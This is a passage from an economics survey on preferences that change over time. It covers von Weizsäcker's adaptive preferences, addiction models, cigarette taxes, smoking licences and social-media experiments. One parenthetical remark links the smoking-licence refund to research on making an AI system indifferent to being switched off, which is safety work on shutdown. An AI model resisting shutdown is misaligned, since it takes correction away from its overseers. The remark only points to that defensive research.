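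Her preferences are *adaptive* if, whenever she prefers *y* to *x* while used to *x*, she also prefers *y* to *x* once she is used to *y*. The woman who wanted to move to Paris meets this condition. So does the woman who prefers whichever city she lives in, because she never prefers the other city. Fixed tastes meet it automatically. Von Weizsäcker (2012), in *Democracy, the Market, and Human Behaviour*, describes a piano owner with the opposite, *anti-adaptive* tastes. The owner sells the piano for €500, misses it, comes to value it at €700 and buys it back at that price. Each trade seemed good at the time, but the owner ends up with the same piano and €200 less.

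An *improvement sequence* is a series of baskets in which she prefers each one to the last, by the tastes that the last one induced. Imagine a woman who has always eaten plain food. She would like mild curry better, but hot curry less. Once she is used to mild curry, she prefers hot. Suppose that her ratings, on a common scale, are these:

| Used to | Plain | Mild | Hot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5 | 6 | 2 |
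| Mild | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| Hot | 3 | 6 | 9 |

At the start she would refuse to switch straight from plain food to hot curry, because she rates plain food 5 and hot curry 2. But she would accept mild curry first and hot curry later, and then she wouldn't want to go back. Von Weizsäcker (2017), in *The Normative Co-evolution of the Market Economy and Democracy*, says that such a person *indirectly* prefers the last basket to the first, and he counts the change as progress.

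His reason is the *Improvement Axiom*. It assumes that people would rather follow an improvement sequence than stay with its starting basket for good, provided they expect that no such sequence leads back to its start. They know their tastes will change, though they may not know how. Von Weizsäcker says this is the only place where he compares one set of tastes with another. He prefers the axiom to the higher-order preferences that Gary Becker and Amartya Sen used, because he thinks those just bring back fixed preferences at a higher level.

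The proviso about returning to the start is necessary, because adaptive preferences alone don't prevent a circle. Von Weizsäcker shows this with three baskets:

| Used to | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | A | C |
| B | C | B | A |
| C | A | C | B |

Each ranking is consistent, and the tastes are adaptive because she still approves of every switch after making it. Yet she will move from A to B to C and back to A, and a trader could charge her a small fee for every switch. Von Weizsäcker argues that anti-adaptive tastes are unlikely to survive because other people would make a living from customers like the piano owner. They could do the same with this woman, so the argument supports tastes that don't go in circles rather than adaptive tastes as such.

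To rule out circles, he adds three conditions. *Continuity* means that a small enough change in the baskets or in her tastes doesn't overturn a strict preference. *Non-satiation* means that, whatever her tastes, she prefers a basket with more of every good. *Regularity* concerns her indifference curves, each of which joins baskets of two goods that she ranks equally. If two sets of tastes give different curves through the same basket, the curves must not meet anywhere else. For more than two goods, he also assumes that if she would go from *x* to *z* by way of *y*, she would also go by way of some mixture of *x* and *z*. Under these conditions, by Theorem 1, a person with adaptive preferences can never follow an improvement sequence back to its start. The theorem doesn't cover the three-basket example because A, B and C are separate items, with nothing in between.

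The full proof is long, but von Weizsäcker gives a short one for the case in which satisfaction under different tastes has a common scale. Let U(*x*; ρ(*z*)) be the satisfaction that *x* gives to someone used to *z*. Assume that nobody gets more from a basket than a person who is used to it. Then along any improvement sequence *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on,

U(*x*₀; ρ(*x*₀)) < U(*x*₁; ρ(*x*₀)) ≤ U(*x*₁; ρ(*x*₁)) < U(*x*₂; ρ(*x*₁)) ≤ U(*x*₂; ρ(*x*₂)) < …

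Each "<" holds because she prefers the next basket by her current tastes, and each "≤" holds because she then gets used to it. She ends up more satisfied than she began, so she can't end with the basket she started with. For the curry eater, the chain is 5, 6, 7, 8, 9. No such numbers exist for the woman with three baskets, because after one trip round the circle her satisfaction from A would have to be greater than itself.

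Theorem 2 goes in the other direction. Suppose no improvement sequence is circular, and her demand at given prices settles at the same point whatever her initial tastes. Then, given continuity and non-satiation, there is a fixed function V such that V(*y*) is greater than V(*x*) exactly when an improvement sequence leads from *x* to *y*. V also describes her settled demand, so it is the long-run utility function of 1971, now for any number of goods. Von Weizsäcker (2014), in *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability*, sums up the two theorems by saying that improvement sequences avoid circles if and only if preferences are adaptive, though the "if" also depends on regularity.

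This is consistent with Pollak's result. When no long-run utility function exists, at least one of the conditions of Theorem 2 must fail. If Pollak's consumer meets the other conditions, she must be able to make a series of changes, each an improvement, that brings her back to where she started.

### Curry and cigarettes

Pollak also had an objection for cases where the function exists. A nonsmoker might prefer not smoking to smoking three packs a day, but choose half a pack over none. Once used to half a pack, he might choose a whole one, and so on up to three. V then ranks three packs a day above none. Pollak, whom Albert and Hahnel quote, was "loath to conclude" that the smoker is better off. He thought the man's willingness to move in small steps showed only that he didn't understand how habits form.

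We can't tell this case from the curry case by rankings. The first table can describe a smoker if its columns stand for no cigarettes, a few, and many, and we subtract 4 from each rating by someone used to a few and 7 from each rating by someone used to many. At every stage, the smoker ranks the options just as the curry eater did, with the same differences in strength. But her satisfaction rises from 5 to 6 when she first tries a few cigarettes, falls to 4 when she moves on to many, and then falls to 2. She continues because she would rate giving up at −4. Her tastes are still adaptive, and they violate only the assumption behind the short proof, because a few cigarettes give her less satisfaction once she is used to them (3) than they did when she was a beginner (6).

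Much therefore depends on the Improvement Axiom. Over four periods, real-time evaluation gives the curry eater 5 + 6 + 8 + 9 = 28 for the sequence, against 20 for staying with plain food. If the assumption behind the short proof holds, real-time evaluation will favour any improvement sequence, because every later number is higher than the first. It gives the smoker 17, against 20 for never starting. Initial evaluation rejects both sequences, by 20 to 15. The axiom is therefore reasonable for people who accept real-time evaluation and whose habits leave them more satisfied. Knowing whether a habit does that requires comparing satisfaction across different tastes, which von Weizsäcker designed the full theory to avoid.

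Christoph Vanberg, in *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*, also finds the axiom more plausible for learning to enjoy the piano than for alcohol or tobacco. He adds that the axiom concerns preferences between whole sequences, whereas the rest of the theory deals with baskets at a single time. Even if the woman would rather work her way up to hot curry than eat plain food for ever, it doesn't follow that hot curry is better for her than plain food. An adviser who drew that conclusion could use it to justify forcing her into the jump she refuses, as a parent forces a child to play the piano.

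Pollak considered judging the change instead by whether a person would accept it if she took full account of its effect on her tastes. He rejected this test because his model of habit describes people who take no account of that effect, and he thought it "schizophrenic" to predict their behaviour in one way and judge their welfare in another. Albert and Hahnel think he rejected it too soon, because people often know that what they do now will shape what they want later, and sometimes do it for that reason. But the formula Pollak considered is a form of real-time evaluation, so it also needs the common scale.

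Another difficulty is that a person may settle at different points depending on where she starts. Von Weizsäcker describes a consumer with a fixed income and two such points, A and B, with B higher on V. At A, no small change she can afford looks attractive. An improvement sequence leads from A to B, but its early steps cost more than her income. She could in principle borrow the money, stop slightly short of B, where she would spend less than she earns, and repay the loan, but she probably won't know the sequence exists. He suspects that the British, the Germans and the Swiss are in this position with their health systems. Each nation strongly prefers its own, so two of the three could probably gain by changing, but none will. If he is right, V ranks the three systems, but the ranking would be hard to discover because nobody has gone through the sequence of changes from one system to another.

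### Sour grapes

"Adaptive" also has a less flattering sense, which Jon Elster illustrated with the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox's preference comes from what is out of his reach, through a process he neither chose nor noticed, so having what he wants is poor evidence that he is well off. Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum applied the point to poverty and oppression, arguing that people deprived all their lives may learn to want very little. Nussbaum described malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh who lacked a reliable supply of clean water and expressed no anger about it until a government programme encouraged them to see their situation as unjust. *Happiness, higher wants, and policy evaluation* (2026) raises a similar problem for governments that rely on surveys of life satisfaction, because institutions may shape the aspirations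 by which people judge their lives.

The difficulty affects anyone who judges policies by whether they satisfy preferences. *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* points out that if Ann prefers an apple to a banana, we could satisfy her preference by giving her the apple or by making her prefer the banana. Most people would give her the apple. But an economy can change her preference without anyone intending it. Albert and Hahnel report that the economist Herbert Gintis used this against the usual case for markets. Economists praise markets for matching what is available to what people want, but the two may match because people's wants have adjusted to what is available. Pollak conceded that if tastes are malleable enough, the theorem that markets give people what they want may mean little more than that "people come to want what they get".

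Von Weizsäcker sees his sense of "adaptive" as closely related to Elster's, since in both a person values what she has more highly than she would if she had something else. But von Weizsäcker's definition describes only how rankings change, without implying that anything is wrong with them. Someone whose tastes never change has adaptive preferences in his sense but not in Elster's.

His theory can even support Nussbaum's view. Suppose a girl whose family has kept her out of school says she doesn't want to go. She might still accept an hour a week, then a day, and eventually be unwilling to give it up. V then ranks schooling above her present life, although she refused it at first. But if she would turn down every possible first step, the theory can't rank schooling higher, even though her refusal may be the clearest sign of how thoroughly she has adapted.

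Non-satiation excludes the hardest case, a person who has less of everything and does not want more. Everyone in the model prefers more of every good, whatever her tastes, so a person can turn against grapes only by coming to care more for something else. If the women in Andhra Pradesh would have accepted clean water without giving up other goods, they already preferred a better situation than the one they had, even though they were content with it. The theory does not apply to them if they would have refused the water.

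### Opportunities instead of satisfaction

Some economists avoid the problem by not asking which preferences to satisfy. James Buchanan argued in 1954 against deriving a single "social preference" from individual preferences, and he judged rules and procedures by whether the people who live under them consent. Viktor Vanberg later distinguished *utility individualism*, which judges a policy by how well it serves people's interests, from *choice individualism*, which requires that they choose for themselves. Sugden's article *The Opportunity Criterion* (2004) proposes a standard based on what a person is free to obtain rather than how well it satisfies her, so her preferences do not have to be coherent. On this approach, it matters that the woman in Berlin can move to Paris, and move back, on terms that other people freely accept, and nobody has to decide which city is better for her.

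Von Weizsäcker says that in a free society a person's choice is legitimate simply because it is hers. Christoph Vanberg replies that this view does not depend on whether tastes are adaptive and does not require a single correct ranking of the alternatives.

The procedural approach handles the case of the women in Andhra Pradesh well, because they lacked clean water whether or not they complained. Sen's approach, which judges people's lives by what they are able to do and be, has the same advantage. It is less helpful when one choice closes off others. The first cigarettes make it harder to be a nonsmoker later, and a country that adopts one health system gives up the rest. Someone then has to judge which opportunities are worth more, probably by consulting people's preferences. Consent has a similar weakness, since people who have grown up under a rule may accept it because they have known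 nothing else.

Von Weizsäcker therefore argues in the 2017 paper that other people may influence a citizen's preferences as long as they compete for that influence and none has a monopoly. He would also let the state intervene in some cases where advertising creates a danger of addiction. The competition condition rules out a sect that controls everything its members hear, but it doesn't cover a habit that a person forms alone.

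### Policies that change tastes

Governments now face these problems in climate policy. Mattauch, Hepburn and colleagues (2022), in *The economics of climate change with endogenous preferences*, model a consumer who divides her spending between a clean good and a dirty one. Policy can change α, the weight she puts on the clean good. A carbon tax may strengthen her wish to protect the environment, or it may weaken it by turning pollution into something she can pay for. They cite evidence of both effects. In a study of food choices by Bruno Lanz and others, a carbon price of £19 a tonne weakened people's own motivation so much that the price would have had to rise by as much as £48 to compensate. A scheme that rewarded buyers of low-emission cars and penalised buyers of high-emission ones had the opposite effect, changing behaviour by more than the prices alone would explain.

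A government that ignores such effects will usually set the wrong tax. It may also undervalue a cycle path, because it counts only the people who already want to cycle, not those who will come to enjoy it. Predicting how tastes will change is enough to meet a fixed emissions target, but judging whether people are better off also requires an evaluator. VoxEU's *For climate economics, preferences can and should be treated as endogenous* gives the example of meat. If people's taste for meat is strong and fixed, a policy that makes them eat less of it may reduce their welfare. If they come to prefer other food, the loss may shrink or disappear, but adding up the gains and losses requires comparing ratings made under different tastes. Mattauch and colleagues make this comparison possible by assuming either a common scale or a higher-order preference, such as a consumer's wish to be someone who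 cares about the environment.

*Endogenous preferences, environmental economics, and welfare* (2026) rejects both assumptions. It argues that a common scale of this kind measures people's experiences rather than their preferences, and that few people have a stable higher-order preference that could settle the matter. For a small intervention, such as moving the cakes in a cafeteria, an adviser can ask which choice fits better with a person's other goals, but a large policy may change those goals too. In 2007 Ljubljana announced a plan to make its city centre car-free. Residents protested, but most approved once the cars had gone. Some may have learned that the shops would stay open, while others may have preferred whatever they were used to.

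Von Weizsäcker would expect this pattern. He argues that when tastes are adaptive, people who favour a project beforehand will still favour it afterwards, but people will also reject some projects they would later have welcomed. He concludes that majority voting tends towards stagnation, and that markets do better because an entrepreneur, such as Steve Jobs at Apple, can launch a product before most people want it. But he treats later approval as a sign of improvement, and people can also come to accept a bad situation, as the women in Andhra Pradesh did.

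The 2026 article proposes treating a person's preferences as a range. Suppose that an energy-saving appliance has an even chance of leaving its owner €1,500 better off or €1,000 worse off. While the appliance is optional, she counts losses double, so it is worth half of €1,500 minus half of €2,000, or −€250. If the law makes it standard, she comes to count gains and losses equally, and it is worth +€250. Based on her preferences, its value lies somewhere between these two figures, which isn't enough to decide whether to require it. The government may then use other evidence about her welfare, such as trial results, but its estimate must stay within the range. It may not impose anything she would reject under every set of conditions in which she was properly informed.

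This protects the women in Andhra Pradesh better than a survey of their satisfaction would, because the range includes how they would value clean water once they were used to it. It gives less protection against a policy that makes people like its results. Such a policy adds favourable valuations to the range, and the article excludes only preferences that people form in conditions likely to misinform them. The range also needs a common scale. Euros are suitable for valuing an appliance but much less suitable for comparing ways of life.

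## The smoker and the welfare economics of addiction

Pollak's smoker went by small steps from half a pack a day to three packs, and his tastes seemed to change at each step. George Stigler and Gary Becker would have denied that his tastes changed. *Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences* quotes their 1977 article "De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum", which compares tastes to the Rocky Mountains because both will still be there next year and are the same for everybody. If Stigler and Becker were right, the smoker has one set of preferences all his life, so nobody has to choose between evaluators.

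### One utility function, many pasts

Stigler and Becker treated apparent changes in a person's tastes as changes in a stock that she builds up or runs down. On their account, a woman who listens to more Bach every year has the same desire for musical enjoyment as before, but practice has taught her to get more of it from an hour's listening, so she listens for longer. With heroin, each dose makes later doses less effective, and a user who wants euphoria badly enough takes more to make up for this.

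In 1988 Becker and Kevin Murphy developed this idea into a theory of *rational addiction*, which Gruber and Köszegi, in *Is Addiction “Rational”?* (2001), restate for cigarettes. In each period *t* the smoker has a stock *S*<sub>*t*</sub> of past smoking and smokes a further amount *a*<sub>*t*</sub>. Her stock in the next period is

*S*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = (1 − *d*)(*S*<sub>*t*</sub> + *a*<sub>*t*</sub>),

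where *d* is the share that wears off. Smoking gives her satisfaction *v*(*a*, *S*), which she adds to her satisfaction from everything else she buys.

Two properties make the good addictive. *Reinforcement* means a larger stock makes another cigarette worth more to the smoker, and *tolerance* means a larger stock gives her less satisfaction from any given amount of smoking. Suppose a beginner who has never smoked gets 0 from a day without cigarettes and 3 from a day with a pack, while a heavy smoker gets −10 and −2. The pack is worth 8 to the heavy smoker and 3 to the beginner, but the heavy smoker is worse off than the beginner whether or not she smokes.

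If reinforcement is strong enough, smoking more in one period makes smoking more attractive in the periods next to it. Becker and Murphy call this *adjacent complementarity*. In Gruber and Köszegi's version, in which *v* is quadratic, it holds for a smoker without present bias if

*v*<sub>*aS*</sub> > [δ(1 − *d*)² / (1 − δ(1 − *d*)²)] × (−*v*<sub>*SS*</sub>).

The left side is the amount by which a unit of stock raises the value of another cigarette, and −*v*<sub>*SS*</sub> is the rate at which the damage from each extra unit of stock grows. If δ is 1 and 60% of the stock wears off each period, the fraction in brackets is 0.16/0.84, so reinforcement need only be about a fifth as strong as the growth in damage.

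The rational addict knows all this and smokes anyway if the pleasure is worth it. Suppose a pack costs $3 and does $30 worth of damage to her later health. She buys it only if it is worth at least $33 to her. A $1 tax would stop her from buying packs worth between $33 and $34 to her, which she was right to buy by her own standards. She has no self-interested reason to count the harm she does to others, so the tax should cover only that harm.

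Economists who estimated the harm smokers do to others found surprisingly little. In *A Theory of Government Regulation of Addictive Bads* (2002), Gruber and Köszegi report estimates of 16 cents a pack in 1986 and 37 cents for 1995, while American cigarette taxes averaged 76 cents. The estimates are low because smokers die early and so draw less in pensions and medical care for the old. The economist Kip Viscusi even concluded that smoking saves other people money. Second-hand smoke might add as much as 70 cents a pack, and low birth weight another 42 to 72 cents, though much of that harm falls on smokers' own families, whom they may already take into account.

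Von Weizsäcker thinks economists have kept assuming fixed preferences because they saw no other way to judge an economy by what individuals want, and he counts Stigler and Becker's article as an example. He agrees with them that saying someone chose chocolate ice cream because she prefers chocolate explains nothing. But economists also use preferences to ask how a society of free people could work better, and he finds the assumption of fixed preferences inadequate for that purpose. He objects that higher-order preferences only bring back fixed preferences at a higher level, and the same objection applies to Stigler and Becker's stocks.

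Becker and Murphy's model assumes that a beginner and a heavy smoker rate every combination of current smoking and the stock built up by past smoking with the same function, which puts their welfare on a common scale. This has some justification when people look ahead, because a beginner who starts or refuses reveals how she compares life as a smoker with life as a nonsmoker. But her choice reveals only her own comparison, and the model leaves no room for a smoker who, once hooked, sincerely thinks the habit worthwhile although the beginner did not.

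### Do smokers look ahead?

Rational addicts should smoke less when they expect prices to rise, because a smoker who plans to cut down later has less reason to keep up her habit now. In 1994 Becker, Michael Grossman and Murphy found that American cigarette sales were lower in years before a price rise. Gruber and Köszegi doubted that smokers could have known a rise was coming, because legislatures had enacted only 8 of the 160 state tax changes between 1973 and 1996 at least a year before they took effect. The result also reversed when Gruber and Köszegi allowed each state its own trend in smoking.

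They looked instead at the weeks or months between a legislature's vote for a tax rise and the day it took effect. Sales were a poor measure of smoking in that period because people stock up. After California announced a rise from 10 to 35 cents in November 1988, monthly sales jumped from 6.7 packs per person to 8.7, then fell to about 6. But since 1989 most American birth records have stated how much the mother smokes, which gave Gruber and Köszegi a monthly measure of actual smoking for most states. Mothers smoked less after their state announced a tax rise, though shop prices had hardly moved. An announced rise equal to 10% of the price was associated with a fall of about 1.8% in smoking.

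So at least these women looked ahead. A present-biased smoker who foresees her own behaviour would react the same way, since she too finds today's cigarette less attractive if she expects to smoke less tomorrow. In principle, one could estimate her β (the extra discount on everything after the present) by comparing her responses to a tax one month away and a tax two months away. Gruber and Köszegi tried, but their estimates were too imprecise.

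Their case for present bias therefore rests on other evidence. Eight in ten American smokers said they wanted to quit, and 54% of serious attempts failed within a week. Some smokers tore up a dollar bill for every cigarette above their daily limit, which they would have no reason to do if they could simply follow their plans. Among high-school seniors who smoked, 56% predicted that they would have stopped five years later, but only 31% had. Of those who smoked more than a pack a day, 74% of the ones who had predicted they would stop were smoking five years later, compared with 72% of the ones who had predicted they wouldn't. Viscusi replies that smokers exaggerate their wish to quit in surveys, and that few take up help when they can easily get it. This is a fair reason to doubt the eight-in-ten figure, but it doesn't explain why some smokers tore up dollar bills.

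### A tax on harm to oneself

Gruber and Köszegi added present bias to Becker and Murphy's model of the smoker and changed nothing else. With β = 0.9, the smoker counts only $27 of the $30 that a pack will cost her later. The $3 she leaves out is an *internality*, a cost that her choice imposes on her later self and that she underweights.

To estimate the whole cost, they started with a value of about $6.4 million for a life, inferred from what American workers were paid for risky jobs. On that basis, each year of life lost to smoking costs $99,110. Smokers die 6.1 years early on average, which comes to $30.45 for each pack smoked. This leaves out coughing, illness and every other harm short of death.

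One might expect the right tax to be the neglected tenth, or $3.05. It is lower because a smoker who foresees her own weakness already smokes less today to restrain her later selves. Gruber and Köszegi's formula is

tax = (1 − β)*H* × [1 − δ(1 − *d*)(1 + λ)] / [1 − δ(1 − *d*)(1 + (1 − β)λ)],

where *H* is the $30.45 and λ is the amount by which an extra unit of stock raises current smoking. If β = 0.9 and δ = 1 over a month, *d* = 0.6 and λ = 0.7, the fraction is 0.56 and the tax is $1.70. Other values of *d* and λ gave anything from 33 cents to $2.89. But the lowest figures would require smokers to adjust to a new tax much more slowly than the mothers in the data did, so Gruber and Köszegi put the lower limit at about $1 a pack, on top of any tax for harm to others.

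The tax should be higher still for smokers who don't foresee their weakness. Such a smoker says that one cigarette will do no harm, and she would be right if she later smoked as little as she plans to. Gruber and Köszegi recommend "cautious" paternalism for people who know they have a problem and stricter paternalism for people who don't know it.

Cigarette taxes fall heavily on the poor. The poorest quarter of Americans spent 3.2% of their income on cigarettes, and the richest quarter 0.4%. But poorer smokers also cut down more when prices rise, so they gain more if the tax helps them do what they want. Gruber and Köszegi calculate that this gain probably outweighs the extra burden, unless the poor value their lives much less than the rich do or care much less about the distant future. They also cite a study by Gruber and Sendhil Mullainathan, which found that higher cigarette taxes across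 American states were associated with greater reported happiness among smokers but not among other people. This is hard to explain if smokers are rational addicts.

### Whose verdict on the cigarette?

Suppose a cigarette smoked in period 2 gives 10 units of satisfaction at once and takes away 15 in period 3, and that β = 0.5 and δ = 1.

| Criterion | Value of smoking | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Period-1 self decides | 5 − 7.5 = −2.5 | Don't smoke |
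| Period-2 self decides | 10 − 7.5 = 2.5 | Smoke |
| Long-run criterion | 10 − 15 = −5 | Don't smoke |
| Unanimity | −2.5, 2.5 and −15 for the three selves | None |

If the present self decides, the answer can change from day to day, because each day has a different present self. Gruber and Köszegi use the smoker's long-run preferences as the criterion, arguing that a smoker voting today on a tax that starts tomorrow would vote by them. If the self who exists when the tax begins decided instead, she would want to restrain her later selves but not herself, and the best tax would be somewhat lower.

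Unanimity doesn't rank the two options for a single cigarette, but it can still favour a small tax. Gruber and Köszegi point out that a self who smokes slightly less than she would like loses almost nothing, since she was nearly indifferent to the last cigarette. In return, the tax restrains all her later selves, and each of them inherits a smaller stock, so every self is better off.

Bhattacharya and Lakdawalla disagree with Gruber and Köszegi. A smoker near the end of her life has no later selves to restrain, so a tax only takes her money. The two results differ largely because of what happens to the revenue. Gruber and Köszegi assume that the smoker loses only the cigarettes because the government returns the revenue to her as a lump sum in every period, which few governments do.

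### Never chosen when the other is available

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, look for a criterion that doesn't require anyone to say which self is right. They rely on what a person chooses and don't try to find the true preferences behind her choices. Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, explains why with the example of someone who always shares a prize equally with a partner to avoid feeling guilty. She might be happier if somebody else gave her the whole prize, but none of her choices could reveal this, because having a choice makes her responsible for the result.

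Their rule is that *x* beats *y* if she never chooses *y* when *x* is available. This gives the same ranking as ordinary economics when her choices are consistent, but no ranking when they conflict. For example, if she would refuse the cigarette in period 1 but take it in period 2, neither smoking nor abstaining beats the other.

Bernheim and Rangel work out exactly when one course of action beats another for a present-biased consumer. The winning course must come out ahead however the decision is spread over time, even if each self in turn has a chance to give in. Its later benefits are therefore multiplied by βδ for each period of delay, while its rival's are discounted by β only once. If we apply this to monthly satisfaction, with Gruber and Köszegi's β of 0.9 and with δ = 1, thirty years at one unit a month count as only 10 for the course that must win, but as 324 for its rival. Bernheim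 and Rangel accept that the rule may be useful only for short-term problems such as procrastination. Since the deaths smoking causes usually come decades later, the rule can hardly ever rank abstaining above smoking.

They suggest two ways to get more definite answers, both of which exclude some of the person's choices. The first counts only decisions she makes all at once and in advance, because a decision made in stages doesn't express any single point of view. For ordinary saving and spending plans, the first self's ranking then determines the answer, and if the first period is short, the result is close to that of the long-run criterion. But excluding decisions made in stages already excludes most of those in which people give in.

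The other way is to exclude mistakes. American visitors to London sometimes step in front of traffic because they look left, and nobody concludes that they wanted to be hit. Bernheim and Rangel define a mistake as a choice that a person makes while misunderstanding her options and that conflicts with what she chooses when she understands them.

Bernheim and Rangel had already applied this idea to addiction in 2004. In their model, a person is normally in a "cold" state, in which she weighs the consequences of using a drug. Cues associated with past use, such as the smell of smoke or the company of other smokers, can put her into a "hot" state, in which she uses the drug whatever her preferences are. The more she has used it, the more easily this happens. When she is cold she foresees the danger, and she may avoid the cues or enter treatment. Bernheim and Rangel cite evidence that the brain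 learns to forecast rewards from cues, and that addictive drugs disrupt this learning, so that the forecast differs greatly from the pleasure that follows. They conclude that we should ignore what the addict chooses when the cues are present and be guided by what she chooses when they are absent, for example when she commits herself in advance. If cues trigger the smoker's cigarette in period 2, only her refusal in period 1 counts.

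The model also weakens the case for a tax. A higher price may make someone in the cold state reconsider smoking, but in the hot state she smokes as much as before and pays more for it. Restricting advertising or making treatment cheaper would help her more.

Whether a smoker's choice should count depends largely on whether a cue distorts her forecast of how much she will enjoy a cigarette or simply makes her want one more. She may say that a cigarette with friends is the one she really enjoys, and that choice should count unless there is evidence that she has misjudged it. Bernheim and Rangel propose to settle such disputes with evidence from psychology and neuroscience about how people process information. Whether she misjudged the cigarette is a narrower question than which self is the true one, and researchers can at least investigate it. But such evidence doesn't help when a smoker understands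 her options perfectly both with and without the cue and still chooses differently.

### A licence to smoke

Bhattacharya and Lakdawalla keep the unanimity criterion and design a policy to satisfy it. The early self wants restraint, so they make her pay for it. In period 1 she may buy a smoking licence, which commits her to a cigarette tax in period 2 and entitles her to a refund that the government fixes in advance.

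Suppose cigarettes cost $5 a pack and she would normally buy ten packs in period 2. The licence adds a tax of $2, and the government predicts that she will then buy seven, so it sets the refund at $14. Seven packs cost her $49 less the $14, or $35, which is what seven packs would have cost without the tax. But she gets the $14 however much she smokes, so an eighth pack costs her $7 instead of $5. She smokes less, though she is hardly any poorer. (Researchers have proposed a similar compensation to make an AI system indifferent to being switched off.)

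With a very small tax, the refund leaves the period-2 self as well off as before. With a $2 tax she loses a little, because before the tax she could have bought seven packs for $35 and preferred ten. The refund would have to be slightly larger to make up for this. Bhattacharya and Lakdawalla add a small payment in period 3, so both later selves gain. The government keeps the licence fee, and the period-1 self also gains if the licence costs less than the restraint is worth to her.

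A consistent smoker would decline the licence, so the licence, unlike a general tax, doesn't burden people who have no self-control problem. In Bhattacharya and Lakdawalla's formula, the most a smoker will pay is proportional to β(1 − β), with everything else fixed. This amount is greatest when β is one half and zero when β is 1 or 0. When β is 0, the smoker cares nothing for her future, so she won't pay to protect it.

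The later self will want to cheat by keeping the refund and buying untaxed cigarettes. Bhattacharya and Lakdawalla would have shops check every customer's licence, and would fine anyone who had paid less tax than her refund. The early self can also cheat. A heavy smoker might choose a light smoker's licence, which has a smaller refund, to keep her later self short of money. To prevent this, the scheme lets the later self cancel the licence for a small fee.

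Naive smokers are a harder problem because they won't buy a licence, though they may need one more than anybody else. The government could force them to have one, but Bhattacharya and Lakdawalla admit that this would be paternalism, and the policy would lose its main attraction, which is that every self would accept it.

### Taking sides

Whitman (2006), in *Against the New Paternalism*, a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, accepts for the sake of argument that a person has several selves, but objects that a tax favours one of them. He draws on Ronald Coase's analysis of disputes between neighbours. An airport's noise harms the people who live nearby, but closing the airport would harm its passengers, and we can't tell from the conflict alone which harm is greater. Similarly, the smoker's present self harms her later self by smoking, but enforcing her later self's interests harms her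 present self. Getting her never to wait would make her choices as consistent as getting her always to wait. Whitman adds that some people, such as misers, workaholics and anorexics, have the opposite problem.

Whitman adds that the later self may be able to avoid the harm more easily, perhaps by exercising or taking medicine, and that the selves can bargain with each other. This works better for his own example of cakes than for cigarettes, since exercise can't restore the six years of life a smoker loses. Gruber and Köszegi also doubt that private bargains can solve the problem. If one firm sold an injection that made smoking painful, another would sell the antidote, and it is hard to prove in court that somebody smoked. A small tax with a full refund doesn't take sides between the selves, because every self gains from it, but Whitman's objection does apply to the full tax of a dollar or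 more that Gruber and Köszegi calculate from the long-run criterion.

Rasmusen (2012), in *Internalities and Paternalism*, also thinks it arbitrary to follow the earliest self, because a year later someone else will be the earliest self still living. People can also commit themselves foolishly, as when a man at a party promises to climb Mount Everest without oxygen next year so he can boast about it tonight. Strotz's rule would exclude that promise because it brings an immediate reward, but it wouldn't exclude a vote for next year's cigarette tax.

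Rasmusen tries a different criterion, which economists use when a policy helps some people and hurts others. A change is an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, even if they don't pay. This criterion can justify a ban on smoking even when the smoker has no present bias. Suppose a smoker has β = 1 but is impatient, with δ = 0.6. She can't borrow, the interest rate is zero and a dollar buys one unit of satisfaction. The cigarette is worth 10 − 0.6 × 15 = 1 to her, so she smokes. Suppose instead that she gives it up and receives $5 from her later self. She loses 1 by not smoking, gains 5 from the money, and loses 3 because she cares about her later self, who is $5 poorer. She is 1 better off, and her later self, who avoids a loss of 15 and pays $5, is 10 better off.

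This is awkward for the theory of rational addiction, in which only harm to others justifies a tax. That conclusion follows only if we rank the smoker's whole life by the preferences she has when she plans it. But Rasmusen's argument depends on her being unable to borrow. If she can borrow or save freely, she will do so until she values an extra dollar now no more than leaving it to her later self. The $5 then no longer tempts her, and without present bias the case for a ban disappears. If she saves a lot because she cares about her later self, she will refuse the payment that would have persuaded her to help that self by not smoking. Rasmusen takes this as a sign that the criterion is doubtful when the two parties care about each other.

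Thomas Firey, in the Cato Institute's magazine *Regulation*, questions the later self's authority. She may never exist, since a smoker could die in a car crash next year. She also might not know best. Firey now wishes he had invested the money he spent on beer as a student, but he doubts that he would have been better off staying in his room to read the investment pages. Even if the later self did know best, he thinks she would have no right to overrule the earlier one.

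The first point is partly about arithmetic, because the six lost years are an average over smokers who die of many different causes. The second would be a good argument against final evaluation, but Gruber and Köszegi instead consult the smoker's preferences about future periods, which are often those of someone still young and healthy. Firey's third point is about rights, and no calculation of costs can answer it. A voluntary licence respects the right he has in mind, at least when the smoker buys it, though her later self might raise the same objection to being taxed.

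### Evidence from phones

Phone use is easier to experiment with than smoking, since nobody can ethically make people start smoking. For *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song recruited about 2,000 American adults and installed an app that recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They offered a random group $50 for each hour they cut from their average daily use over three weeks. Another random group could use the app to set their own daily time limits but weren't paid to do so.

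The payments cut use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments ended, the group offered them still used these apps 19 minutes a day less than the others, as one would expect if use is a habit. The people who could set limits cut their use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, although they could have cut down without the app. So at least some of them wanted to restrain their later selves.

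The experimenters also announced the payments several weeks before they began. A rational addict would start cutting down at once, as the mothers in Gruber and Köszegi's study did when a legislature voted for a tax. The phone users cut down very little in advance, which suggests that they weren't thinking about how today's use would affect tomorrow's. Allcott and his co-authors estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of the time people spend on these apps. This figure compares what people do with what they would do without present bias, so it is a judgement about welfare as well as behaviour, and an evaluator who sided with each present self would call none of that time excessive.

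Newer experiments have measured how people feel when they stop using social media altogether. In a 2025 study by Allcott, Gentzkow and many colleagues, about 35,000 users agreed to leave Facebook or Instagram before the 2020 American election, some for one week and others for six. The six-week group scored better than the one-week group on an index of happiness, anxiety and depression, by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram. By real-time evaluation, leaving was a small improvement. That result is compatible with a larger self-control problem, because people who leave altogether give up the hours they value as well as the ones they regret.

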